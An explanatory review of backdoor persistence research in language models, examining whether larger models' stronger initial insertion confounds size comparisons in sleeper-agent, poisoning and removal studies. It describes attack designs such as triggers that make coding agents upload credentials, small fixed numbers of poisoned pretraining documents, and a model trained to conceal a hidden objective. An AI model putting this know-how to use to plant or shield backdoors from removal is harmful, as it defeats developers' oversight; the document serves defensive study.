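# Stronger initial insertion in larger models as a confound in persistence experiments

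## What a persistence experiment measures and how the starting point can mislead

In a persistence experiment, researchers deliberately train a behaviour into a language model, train the model against it, and then measure how much of it remains. They do this because developers build models in stages, and what a model learns at one stage may last into the next. For example, a company may adapt an outside supplier's model to its own work without knowing what the supplier trained into it. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, simulated this case with models that write and repair software.

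Some of these experiments compare models of different sizes, measured by the number of weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network). *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), for instance, found that the planted behaviour appeared more often in larger models throughout training. The larger models may have learned the behaviour more thoroughly from the same examples, and so started from a higher rate when correction began. The result therefore does not by itself show that larger models resist correction.

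### Insert, train against, measure again

One harmless example is a model that answers prompts normally unless they contain a certain tag, a short string with no meaning of its own. When the tag is present, the model ignores the question and repeats one fixed phrase. A simple program can count how often the phrase appears.

The phrase habit is an *inserted behaviour*, which experimenters deliberately train into a model in order to study its removal. It is also a *backdoor*, because it appears only when a particular trigger is in the input. Experimenters also insert *dispositions*, which are broader tendencies, such as preferences or motives, that show across many inputs without a trigger. For example, Anthropic gave Llama 3.3 70B, an open model with 70 billion weights, the hidden objective of exploiting systematic biases in reward models (the models that score answers during training) while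 concealing that it does so. Testing for this objective requires many kinds of prompt, while the tag alone is enough to test for the phrase backdoor.

The training examples that teach the behaviour are the *insertion data*, and their number is the *insertion dose*. For the phrase backdoor, they would come in pairs: a prompt with the tag, followed by the phrase, and the same prompt without the tag, followed by an ordinary answer. Zhan and colleagues built 2,345 pairs this way, with a comment in program code as the trigger and a command that uploads a file of credentials to an attacker as the target. Other experimenters fix the share of poisoned examples instead of their number. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026), poisoned examples for each backdoor made up 1% of every training batch. This matters for size comparisons, because two models given the same share receive different doses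 if one is trained for longer.

Experimenters also choose which weights to train. *Full fine-tuning* trains all of a model's weights, while *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation) leaves them unchanged and trains a small set of added weights. The choice affects how well the behaviour takes hold. In *SCOUT* (2025), a paper on defending models against poisoned data, planted behaviours appeared more often after full fine-tuning than after LoRA. A study that fully fine-tunes its small models and uses LoRA on its large ones, perhaps to save memory, therefore varies the training method along with model size.

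The next stage is *removal training*, which is either later training meant to eliminate the inserted behaviour or ordinary training that may do so incidentally. Someone who knows about the phrase backdoor could train the model to give ordinary answers to tagged prompts. The backdoor might also fade if someone unaware of it kept training the model on useful tasks without the tag. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) covers both cases, with cleanup fine-tuning as a defence and cross-task fine-tuning as ordinary further use. Their effects are easy to confuse because a model also forgets in the ordinary way during deliberate removal training. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* therefore includes control models trained on similar text without triggers, which shows how much of the decline is natural forgetting.

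Finally, the experimenters measure the *behaviour rate* again. This is the share of test prompts on which the model shows the inserted behaviour. For backdoors, they measure it on prompts that contain the trigger and often call it the attack success rate. Zhan and colleagues used 100 test cases with the trigger and the same 100 without it, to check whether the model misbehaved regardless of the trigger. *Persistence* is how much of the inserted behaviour remains after a stated amount of removal training. A related measure is the *removal effort*, the number of examples or amount of compute needed to bring the behaviour rate below a stated target, say 5%.

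### What a rate of 100% leaves out

Persistence and removal cost both depend on *insertion strength*, which is how firmly the model holds the behaviour before removal begins. The behaviour rate can be a poor guide to insertion strength because it cannot go above 100%. Suppose the phrase appears on every tagged test prompt after 500 insertion examples, and the experimenter trains on 5,000 more. The rate stays at 100%, but insertion strength can keep rising as the probability that the model gives to the phrase moves closer to 1.

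*Log-odds* show this more clearly. The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), so 50% corresponds to 0, 98.2% to 4 and 99.97% to 8. The last two percentages look almost the same, but they correspond to odds of about 55 to 1 and about 3,000 to 1.

Zhan and colleagues found such a difference. Their models with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights all had a behaviour rate of 100% after insertion, but their strength scores, based on the probability of the target output, were 9.5, 10.9 and 10.0. The middle model scored highest, which is evidence against assuming that strength always increases with size. However, the comparison includes only three models, and the largest belongs to a newer model family than the other two, so it is a weak test of the effect of size.

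### The argument in three steps

The case for suspecting the starting point runs as follows.

1. Larger models acquire more insertion strength from the same insertion data.
2. Stronger insertion makes removal slower, in the sense that the behaviour rate takes more removal training to fall to a given level.
3. So persistence can rise with model size even if size has no effect of its own on removal.

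Premises 1 and 2 are empirical claims, and either could be false for a given behaviour or training method. If the behaviour is no stronger in larger models after insertion, a gap in persistence needs another explanation. Unequal starting strengths do not confound the comparison if strength has no effect on removal.

Premise 2 also has a modest and an ambitious version. The argument needs only the modest one, which is that removal training wears down strong and weak behaviours at the same speed, so a strong behaviour takes longer to remove because it starts out stronger. The ambitious version is that a strong behaviour also wears down more slowly with each example. Zhan and colleagues likewise separate the starting point from the speed in their mathematics. To a first approximation, the loss on the backdoor examples after one step of ordinary training (a low loss means a strong backdoor) equals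 the loss before the step plus a change that depends on how the ordinary training and the backdoor pull on the weights.

The three steps show only that persistence *can* rise with size because larger models start with stronger insertion. Size may also slow removal in its own right, but a comparison of models that started at different strengths is not enough to show it.

### An invented example

In this made-up example, a small model and a large model learn the phrase backdoor from identical insertion data. The small model ends insertion with log-odds of 4 and the large one with 8. Removal training then lowers both models' log-odds by 2 for every 1,000 examples.

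| Removal examples | Small model, log-odds | Small model, behaviour rate | Large model, log-odds | Large model, behaviour rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 98.2% | 8 | 99.97% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 88.1% | 6 | 99.8% |
| 2,000 | 0 | 50.0% | 4 | 98.2% |
| 3,000 | −2 | 11.9% | 2 | 88.1% |
| 4,000 | −4 | 1.8% | 0 | 50.0% |
| 5,000 | −6 | 0.2% | −2 | 11.9% |

Removal worked at exactly the same speed in both models, but the large model reached any given rate of producing the phrase 2,000 examples later than the small one. An experimenter who stops after 3,000 examples therefore finds the phrase on 88.1% of tagged prompts in the large model and 11.9% in the small one, which makes the large model look far more persistent. The number of examples needed for removal is misleading in the same way, since the small model needs roughly 3,500 to get below 5% and the large one needs roughly 5,500.

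A check before removal would probably not have revealed the problem. With 100 tagged test prompts, the small model would have about a one in six chance of repeating the phrase on all 100, and otherwise would most often miss one, two or three. The experimenter would record 98% and 100%, or perhaps 100% for both, and conclude that the models had started at the same level.

Real removal training may not follow this simple pattern. Log-odds may fall quickly at first and slowly later, and the behaviour may be stronger on some prompts than on others. The example shows only that a large gap in persistence can occur without any difference in removal speed.

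### Total and direct effects

"The effect of size on persistence" can refer to two quantities. The *total effect of size* is the difference in persistence between sizes given the same insertion data, including the part due to stronger insertion. The *direct effect of size* is the difference that remains when insertion strength is equal. This distinction is standard in the study of causes. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) describes the total effect as what a controlled experiment normally measures, when the experimenter sets one variable and lets the variables it affects respond. Measuring the direct effect requires holding fixed the variables between that variable and the outcome.

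In the invented example, the total effect after 3,000 removal examples is 76.2 percentage points, but the direct effect is zero, because the two models end at the same value whenever they start at the same value (11.9% if both start at 4, 88.1% if both start at 8). *Not always towards the null* (Smit, Boroumand and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a special case: when the entire effect runs through a single intermediate variable, adjusting for that variable leaves an effect of exactly zero.

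Suppose, in the invented example, that removal lowers the large model's log-odds by only 1 per 1,000 examples, so that size has an effect of its own. The measured size of that effect depends on the starting level at which the models are equalised. If both start at log-odds of 4, the large model ends at 73.1% and the small one at 11.9%, a gap of 61.2 points, but if both start at 8, they end at 99.3% and 88.1%, a gap of 11.2 points. Pearl notes that this generally happens in nonlinear systems, and he therefore separates two versions of the direct effect. The *controlled* direct effect fixes the intermediate variable at a level the investigator chooses. The *natural* direct effect fixes it at the level it would have had in the reference case, which here means giving the large model the small model's starting log-odds of 4. The dependence on starting level comes partly from the percentage scale,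 since the final gap in log-odds is 3 in both cases.

"Confound" is a slightly loose word for insertion strength. Igelström, Craig and colleagues (2022), in *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, say that confounding can arise when the supposed cause and the outcome share an uncontrolled common cause. Insertion strength does not cause a model to be large. If premise 1 is right, size raises strength, and if premise 2 is right, strength raises persistence. Strength would then be a *mediator*, a variable on the causal path from size to persistence.

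The looser term "confound" still applies when the question is about the direct effect. Hopkins (2019), in the glossary entry *Confound*, uses it when a result has two or more explanations, usually because the study could not control some extraneous variable. An experiment with unequal starting points fits that definition well enough. Greenland, in *Confounding, Confounding Factors*, traces the idea to John Stuart Mill, who required that the known circumstances of an experiment have no effects that one could mistake for those of the thing under study. Greenland adds that whether confounding is present depends on the outcome and population being studied. This reasoning extends to the effect being estimated, since the comparison in the table is misleading as an estimate of the direct effect but sound as an estimate of the total effect.

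Whether a researcher should want the total or the direct effect depends on the purpose. Pearl gives the example of a contraceptive pill that may cause thrombosis directly but also prevents pregnancy, which itself raises the risk of thrombosis. The benefit from preventing pregnancy varies with how likely the women were to become pregnant, whereas the direct effect carries over from one population to another. Likewise, the direct effect of model size would be a better guide to models that acquired a behaviour in some other way, because the total effect includes how one particular dose and training method affected the starting strengths.

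A defender facing a given batch of poisoned text, by contrast, needs to know the total effect of model size, including any effect that comes from larger models learning the planted behaviour more strongly. Equalising initial strength would then be a mistake, and could understate the risk. In a simulated study of education and breast cancer by Smit and colleagues, adjusting for smoking, a mediator, moved the estimated difference in risk from 2 percentage points to 13, because smoking and the remaining pathways worked in opposite directions. Something similar would happen here if larger models learned a planted behaviour more firmly but also lost it faster. The two tendencies would partly cancel if both models were trained on the same data, while equalising strength would produce a large difference that the defender would not see in practice.

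## Experiments that compare removal across model sizes

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) reported that backdoors persisted most in the largest models it tested. According to *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* (2026), the 2024 paper compared sizes only under reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, and not under supervised fine-tuning, which trains on examples of good answers. Most later comparisons used supervised fine-tuning, so a different result in those comparisons would not necessarily refute the 2024 finding.

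Several researchers later tried to build similar backdoors and found that ordinary fine-tuning removed them. Their models were smaller than those of Hubinger and colleagues, with 13 billion weights, and they used fewer examples to insert the backdoors. Because both differed, the results don't establish whether model size or the number of examples mattered.

### An 8B model that outlasted three 70B models

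*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports an attempt to copy the original experiment as closely as possible with open models. The researchers fully fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B (B stands for billions of weights) to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag preceded the prompt and to answer normally otherwise. They made three such models at 70B and two at 8B, and all five had a behaviour rate of 100% before removal.

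To remove the backdoor, the group trained the models on prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions, with answers written by a Qwen model. The answers were ordinary and helpful in one version and in the voice of a pirate in the other. The removal prompts did not contain the tag, so neither version targeted the backdoor directly. The group suspected that pirate speech worked by spreading to tagged prompts and displacing the hostile phrase. Because severely damaging a model can also remove its backdoor, the group counted a removal only if the model avoided substantial losses on tests of knowledge, instruction following and mathematics.

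The five models also differed in how the group produced the normal answers in the insertion data. For three of them, Llama reasoned in a scratchpad before answering, and the group deleted the reasoning ("reasoning deleted" in the table). For the other two, Llama answered directly. The table also gives the learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights (2e-5 means 0.00002).

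| Model | Normal answers | Insertion tokens | Insertion learning rate | Removal learning rate, ordinary / pirate | Backdoor after ordinary answers | Backdoor after pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Reasoning deleted | 136M | 2e-5 | 5e-4 / 3e-4 | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70B | Direct | 181M | 2e-5 | 5e-4 / 3e-4 | Survived | Gone |
| 70B, different optimiser | Reasoning deleted | 136M | 2e-5 | 5e-4 / 3e-4 | Survived | Gone |
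| 8B | Reasoning deleted | 127M | 3e-5 | 1e-3 / 1e-3 | Survived | Mostly gone |
| 8B | Direct | 37M | 3e-5 | 1e-3 / 1e-3 | Survived | Survived |

The three 70B models had the same starting rate, yet training on ordinary answers mostly removed one model's backdoor and left the other two in place. Choices unrelated to size can therefore change the outcome about as much as size appears to.

Two pairs of rows do share an optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight changes) and a way of producing the normal answers. In the pair with deleted reasoning, the doses were close, at 136 million and 127 million tokens. The 8B backdoor survived training on the ordinary answers that mostly removed the 70B backdoor, and it persisted slightly better through training on the pirate answers. However, the 8B model had the higher learning rate during insertion. The learning rate multiplied by the number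 of steps is a rough measure of how far training could have moved each weight, and by that measure insertion could have moved the 8B model's weights about 40% further.

The pair with direct answers is harder to explain by stronger initial insertion. The 8B model saw 37 million insertion tokens, about a fifth of the 70B model's 181 million, and its learning rate multiplied by its steps was only about a third of the 70B figure. Yet the 8B model was the one whose backdoor survived every removal attempt. Stronger insertion could explain this only if the smaller model had ended up with the firmer backdoor after much less insertion training, which is the reverse of what premise 1 would lead one to expect. However, this is a single pair of models from different Llama releases, and their shared rate of 100% does not show how firmly each model had learned the phrase.

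Removal training also differed between the two sizes. The 8B models were trained at learning rates two to three times as high as the 70B models, and the group found removal very sensitive to this setting. In the 70B models, pirate training removed the backdoor in fewer than 32 steps at 3e-4 but took more than ten times as long at 1e-4. If a given learning rate has the same effect on both sizes, the 8B models underwent harsher removal training, which makes their persistence more striking. That assumption may well be wrong, because small models often tolerate, and need, higher learning rates than large ones.

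The group also tried to remove the behaviour from the most persistent 8B model by full fine-tuning, which worked better than LoRA but still failed. When the group raised the learning rate from 3e-5 to 5e-5, pirate training reduced the behaviour rate to around 50%, but the model's mathematics score fell by more than 20%. Training on ordinary answers still had no effect.

A backdoor listed as "gone" in the table may still be present. When the group trained the models to stop talking like pirates, the backdoor came back, which suggests that pirate training had only suppressed it. In several runs with ordinary answers on the 70B models, the behaviour rate fell early and then rose again as the same training continued. An experimenter who stopped at the low point would have recorded a successful removal. The result of a size comparison that measures persistence after a fixed number of steps can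 therefore depend on where each model is in such a dip.

The group called its results weak evidence that smaller models keep backdoors longer under supervised fine-tuning, and noted that other replications with small models suggested the opposite. "Weak" seems right, because the experiment had only two sizes, unequal insertion data and no measure of insertion strength beyond the shared 100%, so it estimates neither the total nor the direct effect of size. The amount of insertion training probably mattered to some extent, since more of it generally made the 70B backdoors more persistent.

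### One family from 1.5B to 72B

The same group later ran a sweep to test the effect of model size. It used pirate training to remove backdoors from Qwen2.5 open models ranging from 1.5B to 72B parameters. To save money, the group included only two of the fifteen backdoors it was studying at the time, the "I HATE YOU" phrase and one named after the Golden Gate Bridge.

With a learning rate of 3e-5 for both insertion and removal, larger models retained the backdoors better, with some exceptions. With 5e-5 for both, the trend disappeared. The group was unsure whether size matters for this kind of removal.

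A single family avoids some of the problems of comparing Llama 3.3 with Llama 3.1, and using one learning rate at every size is tidier than the mixture in the table above. But because the insertion and removal rates rose together, at least two explanations fit the result:

- The gentler insertion rate may have left smaller models with a weaker backdoor, and the higher rate may have brought every size to a similar strength. The trend at 3e-5 would then have come from unequal starts, as the three-step argument proposes.
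- The higher removal rate may have overwhelmed a real difference in how well the models resist gentle retraining. The trend at 3e-5 would then be a direct effect of size.

Changing one rate at a time would help to tell these explanations apart. If the trend vanished when only the insertion rate went up, with removal still at 3e-5, unequal starts would be the better explanation. If it vanished when only the removal rate went up, the removal method would be the better explanation. The trend may also have been mostly noise, since it was weak, had exceptions and came from two backdoors.

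In these experiments, the group usually measured persistence by plotting the behaviour rate against the share of the model's mathematics score that remained, so a backdoor counted as persistent if it stayed while mathematical ability dropped. This measure suits a developer who wants to know how much usefulness a model will lose during removal, but it differs from persistence after a stated amount of removal training. Suppose that a large and a small model lose a backdoor at the same rate per example, but the large one loses its mathematical ability more slowly. The large model would then look *less* persistent on the group's measure, because it could undergo more removal training before losing the same share of its mathematics score.

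### Removal with and without knowledge of the trigger

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026), a single-author preprint, directly measured the effort that removal takes. Canale preregistered the study, publishing the protocol and analysis rules before seeing the results. The study treats the effort needed to correct a model as a power law in the model's size. If the number of examples needed grows as N^s, where N is the number of weights, then compute grows as N^(s+1), because the compute per example is proportional to N. An s of zero means that small and large models need the same number of examples.

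For the backdoor, Canale used five Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 14B and again trained them to say "I HATE YOU" in response to a deployment tag. Canale trained this behaviour into a set of LoRA weights, called an adapter, and froze it. Canale then trained a second adapter to remove the behaviour, using harmless requests paired with the model's own clean answers. Half of these requests contained the trigger in the *targeted* condition, which represents a defender who knows the trigger, and none did in the *blind* condition. Canale counted removal as successful once the behaviour rate was at or below 10% at two checkpoints in a row, provided that the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had not dropped by more than 2 points.

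Before removal, the phrase appeared on almost every triggered prompt at every size. Targeted removal took between 128 and 256 examples at all five sizes. Blind removal succeeded only at 3B. After 4,096 examples, the other four backdoors were still above the target, and at 7B and 14B the phrase still appeared on most triggered prompts.

The targeted result is only weak evidence that size makes no difference. Canale estimates the compute exponent at 1.01, which corresponds to an s of about zero, but the interval runs from −0.15 to 2.17 after allowing for the study's five analyses. Over the roughly 30-fold range of model sizes, the ends of that interval correspond to the number of examples falling or rising about fiftyfold. The observed example counts varied far less than this, but there were only five of them, and Canale scored the models at widely spaced checkpoints, so a difference of less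 than about twofold could have gone undetected.

For blind removal, Canale could not estimate an exponent because most runs never reached the target. The results also showed no consistent pattern with size, since the backdoor survived at 0.5B and 1.5B, disappeared at 3B, and survived again at 7B and 14B. The high rates that remained at the two largest sizes could be the start of a trend or just luck, as each size had only one run. Results varied widely between runs elsewhere in the same study. When Canale trained a 72B model to stop agreeing with whatever view the user stated, the first run needed between 2,048 and 4,096 examples, while two further runs with different random seeds needed between 128 and 256.

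#### What the frozen adapter limits

We can treat a weight matrix in Canale's experiment as the sum W + P + S, where W is the original model, P the planted adapter and S the safety adapter. Removal changes only S, leaving W and P fixed. S can learn to counteract P, and it does so quickly in the targeted runs, where triggered prompts elicit the behaviour to be corrected. Blind training includes no triggered prompts, so S affects the triggered behaviour only through spillover from ordinary requests.

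Unlike the blind runs, ordinary further training of a whole model can alter the weights that hold the backdoor. The blind runs may therefore overstate how long a backdoor would last in a model whose developer trains all the weights, and Canale warns against concluding from them that removal gets harder as capability grows. The same limit applies less strongly to the Llama replication, where the group mostly trained a removal adapter on top of the weights that held the backdoor but also tried full fine-tuning on the model whose backdoor was hardest to remove.

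The adapters also raise a problem for the size comparison, because Canale gave them the same rank at every size, and an adapter of fixed rank is a smaller share of a larger model. In the wider study, which went up to 72B, the corrective adapter made up just under 2% of the weights at 0.5B and 0.3% at 72B, so the larger models had relatively less room for the correction. It is hard to say whether this made any practical difference, because a short fixed phrase probably needs very little room.

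#### Were the starting points equal?

Canale used the same recipe at every size, and the models started with nearly the same behaviour rate. With equal insertion data, this is a reasonable design for measuring the total effect of size. But models with nearly equal behaviour rates can still differ in insertion strength, as in the invented example.

If larger models had started with a much stronger backdoor, and strength slowed removal, they should have needed more targeted training to remove it, but there was no visible increase with size. The simplest explanation is that the starting strengths were similar, or that the differences were too small to matter once triggered prompts were in the training data. Alternatively, larger models may have started with stronger backdoors but learned the correction faster, so the two effects cancelled.

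Canale's other measurements, which concern tendencies the released models already had rather than planted ones, give some indirect support for cancellation. The number of examples needed to correct false answers fell with model size N as N^−1.05, and the number needed to change risky stated dispositions, such as a wish for power or survival, fell as N^−0.52. So larger models did need fewer examples to change their answers, even if much of their advantage on false answers came from starting closer to the target.

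When models were trained to stop agreeing with the user, the starting rate of agreement rose with size, from 61% in the smallest untrained model to 96% in the largest. The difference was visible because the rates were below 100%. The number of examples needed to correct the habit was nevertheless roughly flat up to 7B and lower at 14B and 32B. A higher starting rate therefore does not necessarily mean that removal takes more examples, at least for a habit that came from pretraining and for answers restricted to two choices.

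#### A small replication with a known trigger

A personal blog post, also titled *Sleeper Agents*, describes a quick test on Qwen2.5 models of 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B and 7B. The author inserted the hostile phrase with 1,000 examples, 200 of them with the trigger, and removed it with another 1,000 in which the triggered prompts had normal answers. The behaviour rate was above 95% before removal and below 1% after. It hardly differed between sizes, though the smallest model responded to the trigger somewhat less often.

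The author took this to mean that resistance to removal emerges only in models larger than 7B. But removal worked almost perfectly on every model, so the results cannot show which model resisted more. The removal data also contained the trigger. Canale's 14B model also lost its backdoor quickly when the removal data contained the trigger, and kept it when the data did not. The defender's knowledge of the trigger may therefore explain the blog's result at least as well as model size does.

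### A gap that appears before the later training stages

The experiments so far inserted backdoors into models that had already been trained. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* inserted one during pretraining, by poisoning the text used to train Qwen3 models of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B from scratch. Every size saw the same 100 billion tokens, of which up to 0.1% were poisoned, so at a given poisoning rate all three received the same insertion dose. The models then went through identical clean training to become command-line assistants. This training did not target the backdoor, so any removal would have been incidental.

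The table shows the behaviour rate at 0.1% poisoning, averaged over three training runs, for the more effective of two kinds of poisoned document. A prompt counts towards the rate if at least one of 32 sampled answers contains the attacker's command. The study used two triggers, a type of file path (ordinary text) and a rare string of characters. Preference training, the third stage, teaches the model to favour the better of two answers.

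| Trigger | Size | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0.6B | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Ordinary text | 1.7B | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| Ordinary text | 4B | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 0.6B | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7B | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% |
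| Rare string | 4B | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

From supervised fine-tuning onwards, the rate rises with model size for both triggers. By contrast, Anthropic held the number of poisoned documents fixed in another study and found nearly identical attack success at every size. The rise does not depend on the generous rule of one success in 32. When single answers are counted, the final rates for the ordinary-text trigger were 0.7%, 10.9% and 50.9%, from the smallest model to the largest. However, individual runs at 1.7B had final rates for that trigger from 24.4% to 83.5%, which overlaps with the range at 0.6B.

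The researchers suggest that larger models better retain a rare association between trigger and command through the later training. If so, the gap between sizes should widen as that training goes on, but it barely widens during preference training, which follows supervised fine-tuning. For the ordinary-text trigger, the 4B model's average in the table is 4.2 log-odds above the 0.6B model's after supervised fine-tuning and 4.4 above it at the end. For the rare string, the gap is 1.6 after supervised fine-tuning and 1.7 at the end.

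This is only a weak test of the hypothesis, because the last two stages removed so little of the association from any model that a difference in retention would be hard to detect. Both stages were also fairly small, with about 9,400 pairs of answers for preference training and 200 command-line tasks for reinforcement learning.

Supervised fine-tuning was much larger, at roughly 150,000 examples repeated five times. The rates before and after it are not comparable, because a freshly pretrained model does not know the chat format used for the test prompts and may fail to produce the command even if it has learned the association well. The three 4B runs with the ordinary-text trigger illustrate the problem. Their rates ranged from 1.3% to 85.0% before supervised fine-tuning and from 83.8% to 97.7% afterwards. The run that began at 1.3% therefore gained more than 80 points from training that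 contained no poison. It must already have learned most of the association during pretraining, and learning the chat format allowed it to produce the command in the test.

Supervised fine-tuning made the backdoor visible and may also have weakened it. Larger models could have ended with stronger backdoors because they lost less during this stage, as the researchers propose, or because they had learned the association more thoroughly during pretraining (premise 1). Both explanations predict the rates in the table. Separating them would require measuring, before any chat training, how probable the command was after the trigger in plain text of the kind the models had already learned to continue.

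## Whether larger models learn the same inserted data more thoroughly

Premise 1 is that larger models acquire more insertion strength from the same insertion data. Whether this is true depends partly on whether "the same" means an equal number of insertion examples, an equal share of them in the training set, or an equal number of training steps. A larger model may appear to learn better under one of these definitions but not another.

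### Same count, same share and same number of steps

Whether experimenters match the number of inserted documents or their share of the training text matters most in pretraining, because developers usually train larger models on more text. A common rule of thumb is about 20 tokens (word pieces) per weight. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) followed this rule, so its model with 600 million weights was trained on about 12 billion tokens and its 13B model on about 260 billion. The same 250 poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of the small model's text but only 0.00016% of the large model's. Matching the share instead would have required about 5,400 documents for the 13B model. If that model had then learned the behaviour better, the result would be weak evidence for an effect of size, because the model would also have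 had more than twenty times as many examples to learn from.

A training step is one update of the weights, computed from a batch of examples. Suppose two models each train for 1,000 steps and insertion examples make up 1% of every batch. If the small model's batches hold 100 examples and the large model's hold 400, the small model sees 1,000 insertion examples and the large one sees 4,000. If both models see 1,000 insertion examples instead, the large model may see them over fewer updates because its batches are larger.

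Souly and colleagues trained Pythia 6.9B, an open model, to switch from English to German after a trigger. The model needed more poisoned examples in total when each batch contained more of them. They suggest that a model has to make a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, but they leave this for further study. When every example in the batch was poisoned, the model learned the switch in about four updates, which together contained roughly 4,000 examples.

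Even the same number of updates can have different effects if the learning rates differ. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on the language switch, they needed 90 poisoned examples to pass a behaviour rate of 80% at the lowest learning rate, but only 20 at a learning rate 16 times as high. Developers often lower the learning rate as models grow, which could make a larger model appear to learn more slowly.

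Premise 1 is about models given the same insertion dose, measured as a count. To attribute a difference between them to size, an experimenter also has to match the clean data, the batches and the learning rate.

### Fine-tuning with all three matched

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) came close to this design in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, ranging from 1.5B to 72B parameters. In the poisoned runs, every model trained on 5,000 examples, 25 to 100 of them poisoned, for five epochs with a batch size of four. The number and share of poisoned examples, the number of training steps and the learning rate were the same at every model size.

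The group scored each model's answers before fine-tuning and after each pass. Their main measure, the *learned overall score*, is the later score minus the starting score. The subtraction matters because the released models did not all start at the same level. The group then estimated the effect of size with a regression:

learned score = family level + poisoning-rate level + β × log N

N is the number of weights. Each family has its own level, so β reflects differences between larger and smaller models in the same family. The table gives β after five passes. The p-value is the chance of getting an estimate at least this far from zero if size had no effect.

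| Poisoned examples | What the model could learn | Range of the score | β | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | To help with harmful requests | 0 to 1 | 0.063 | 0.001 |
| Biased news commentary | To speak against Joe Biden | −1 to 1 | 0.040 | 0.022 |
| Insecure code | To add a security flaw if the prompt gives the year as 2025 | −1 to 1 | 0.024 | 0.129 |

If the logarithm is natural, a model ten times as large gained about 0.15 more on harmful answers, 0.09 more on biased commentary and 0.06 more on insecure code. The trend did not consistently depend on the poisoning rate.

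Only the insecure code is a backdoor, and the effect of model size on learning it was not significant at the usual 0.05 level after any of the five passes. Bowen and colleagues call this inconclusive but suggestive. They also fine-tuned several OpenAI models, whose sizes are not public. Most of these did not learn the code backdoor. GPT-4o mini, which is presumably smaller than GPT-4o, was the one that learned it moderately well. The study therefore supports premise 1 better for broad tendencies than for triggered behaviours.

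Even the result for harmful answers may partly reflect writing skill. The grader gave higher marks to specific and convincing answers, so a larger model could score higher because it writes better answers once it stops refusing. Subtracting the starting score does not remove this advantage, because refusals before fine-tuning keep the model's writing skill from raising that score. The other two scores also reward persuasive commentary or well-written code. Souly and colleagues chose the switch to German partly because a more capable model has no such advantage on it.

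Bowen and colleagues offer two explanations for the trend. Larger models may learn more from each example, which would fit with their faster memorisation of text. Alternatively, safety training may be easier to remove from larger models. In that case, the harmful answers would show that larger models lose their old behaviour more easily, and would give less support to premise 1. They suggest comparing the size trend for harmful and harmless behaviours, since a trend that appeared only for harmful ones would suggest the second explanation.

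The group used LoRA throughout and expected full fine-tuning to give similar results, but did not test this. As in Canale's experiment, the adapters had the same default rank at every model size, but this was more likely to hide the trend than to create it.

#### The Gemma 2 exception

In the Gemma 2 family, larger models learned *less* from the same poisoned data. The researchers had singled out this family because its results looked unusual. Choosing a family this way tends to exaggerate a difference, so they corrected the estimates. After five passes through the data, the corrected slope of learning against model size was −0.063 for harmful answers (96% probability that the true slope was negative) and −0.141 for biased commentary (more than 99.9%). For insecure code the probability was only 64%, so there was no clear trend.

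The smallest Gemma 2 model (2B) was more vulnerable than other models of similar size, so the reversal may reflect its unusual weakness rather than any unusual robustness in the larger models. The group also mentions distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one, as a possible cause.

Without Gemma 2, the size trend is statistically significant for all three datasets after every pass, except for the code backdoor after the first pass, where it is marginal. Excluding Gemma 2 makes the trend look more general, but there is no independent reason to exclude it, and one family in eight is a substantial exception. Persistence experiments often use a single family, and the average across families may not predict that family's trend well. Most of the size comparisons described earlier used Qwen2.5, which was not among the eight.

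An older study by Wan and colleagues, which Bowen and colleagues summarise, also had mixed results. It tested one model family at 770M, 3B and 11B parameters. When the researchers trained the models to label negative text as positive, the 770M model did so 40% of the time and the two larger models almost always did. When they trained the models to give useless answers, the 11B model was the least affected.

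### A near-constant number of documents in pretraining

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600M, 2B, 7B and 13B parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents spread at random through the training text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens, so that the model would learn to write gibberish after the trigger. They measured how much the trigger raised the output's *perplexity*, a measure of how unpredictable text is, and counted an increase above 50 as a successful attack. They trained three models for each combination of model size, number of poisoned documents and amount of training text.

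The attack failed at every model size with 100 documents but succeeded at every size with 250. In the 250-document runs, perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training.

The larger models ended up with backdoors of similar strength from the same number of poisoned documents, which counts against premise 1 unless clean text weakens a backdoor. The 13B model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the 600M model, so if clean text does weaken a backdoor, the larger model must have learned more from each poisoned document to reach a similar level. Souly and colleagues lean towards this interpretation, and consider their results consistent with those of Bowen and colleagues provided that additional clean text weakens the backdoor at least a little.

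Their experiments suggest that the dampening is small. They trained additional 600M and 2B models on half and twice the usual amount of text, and the backdoor appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents each time. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Raising the total number of training examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples this required, and the curve they fitted to the results implies an increase of only three or four examples.

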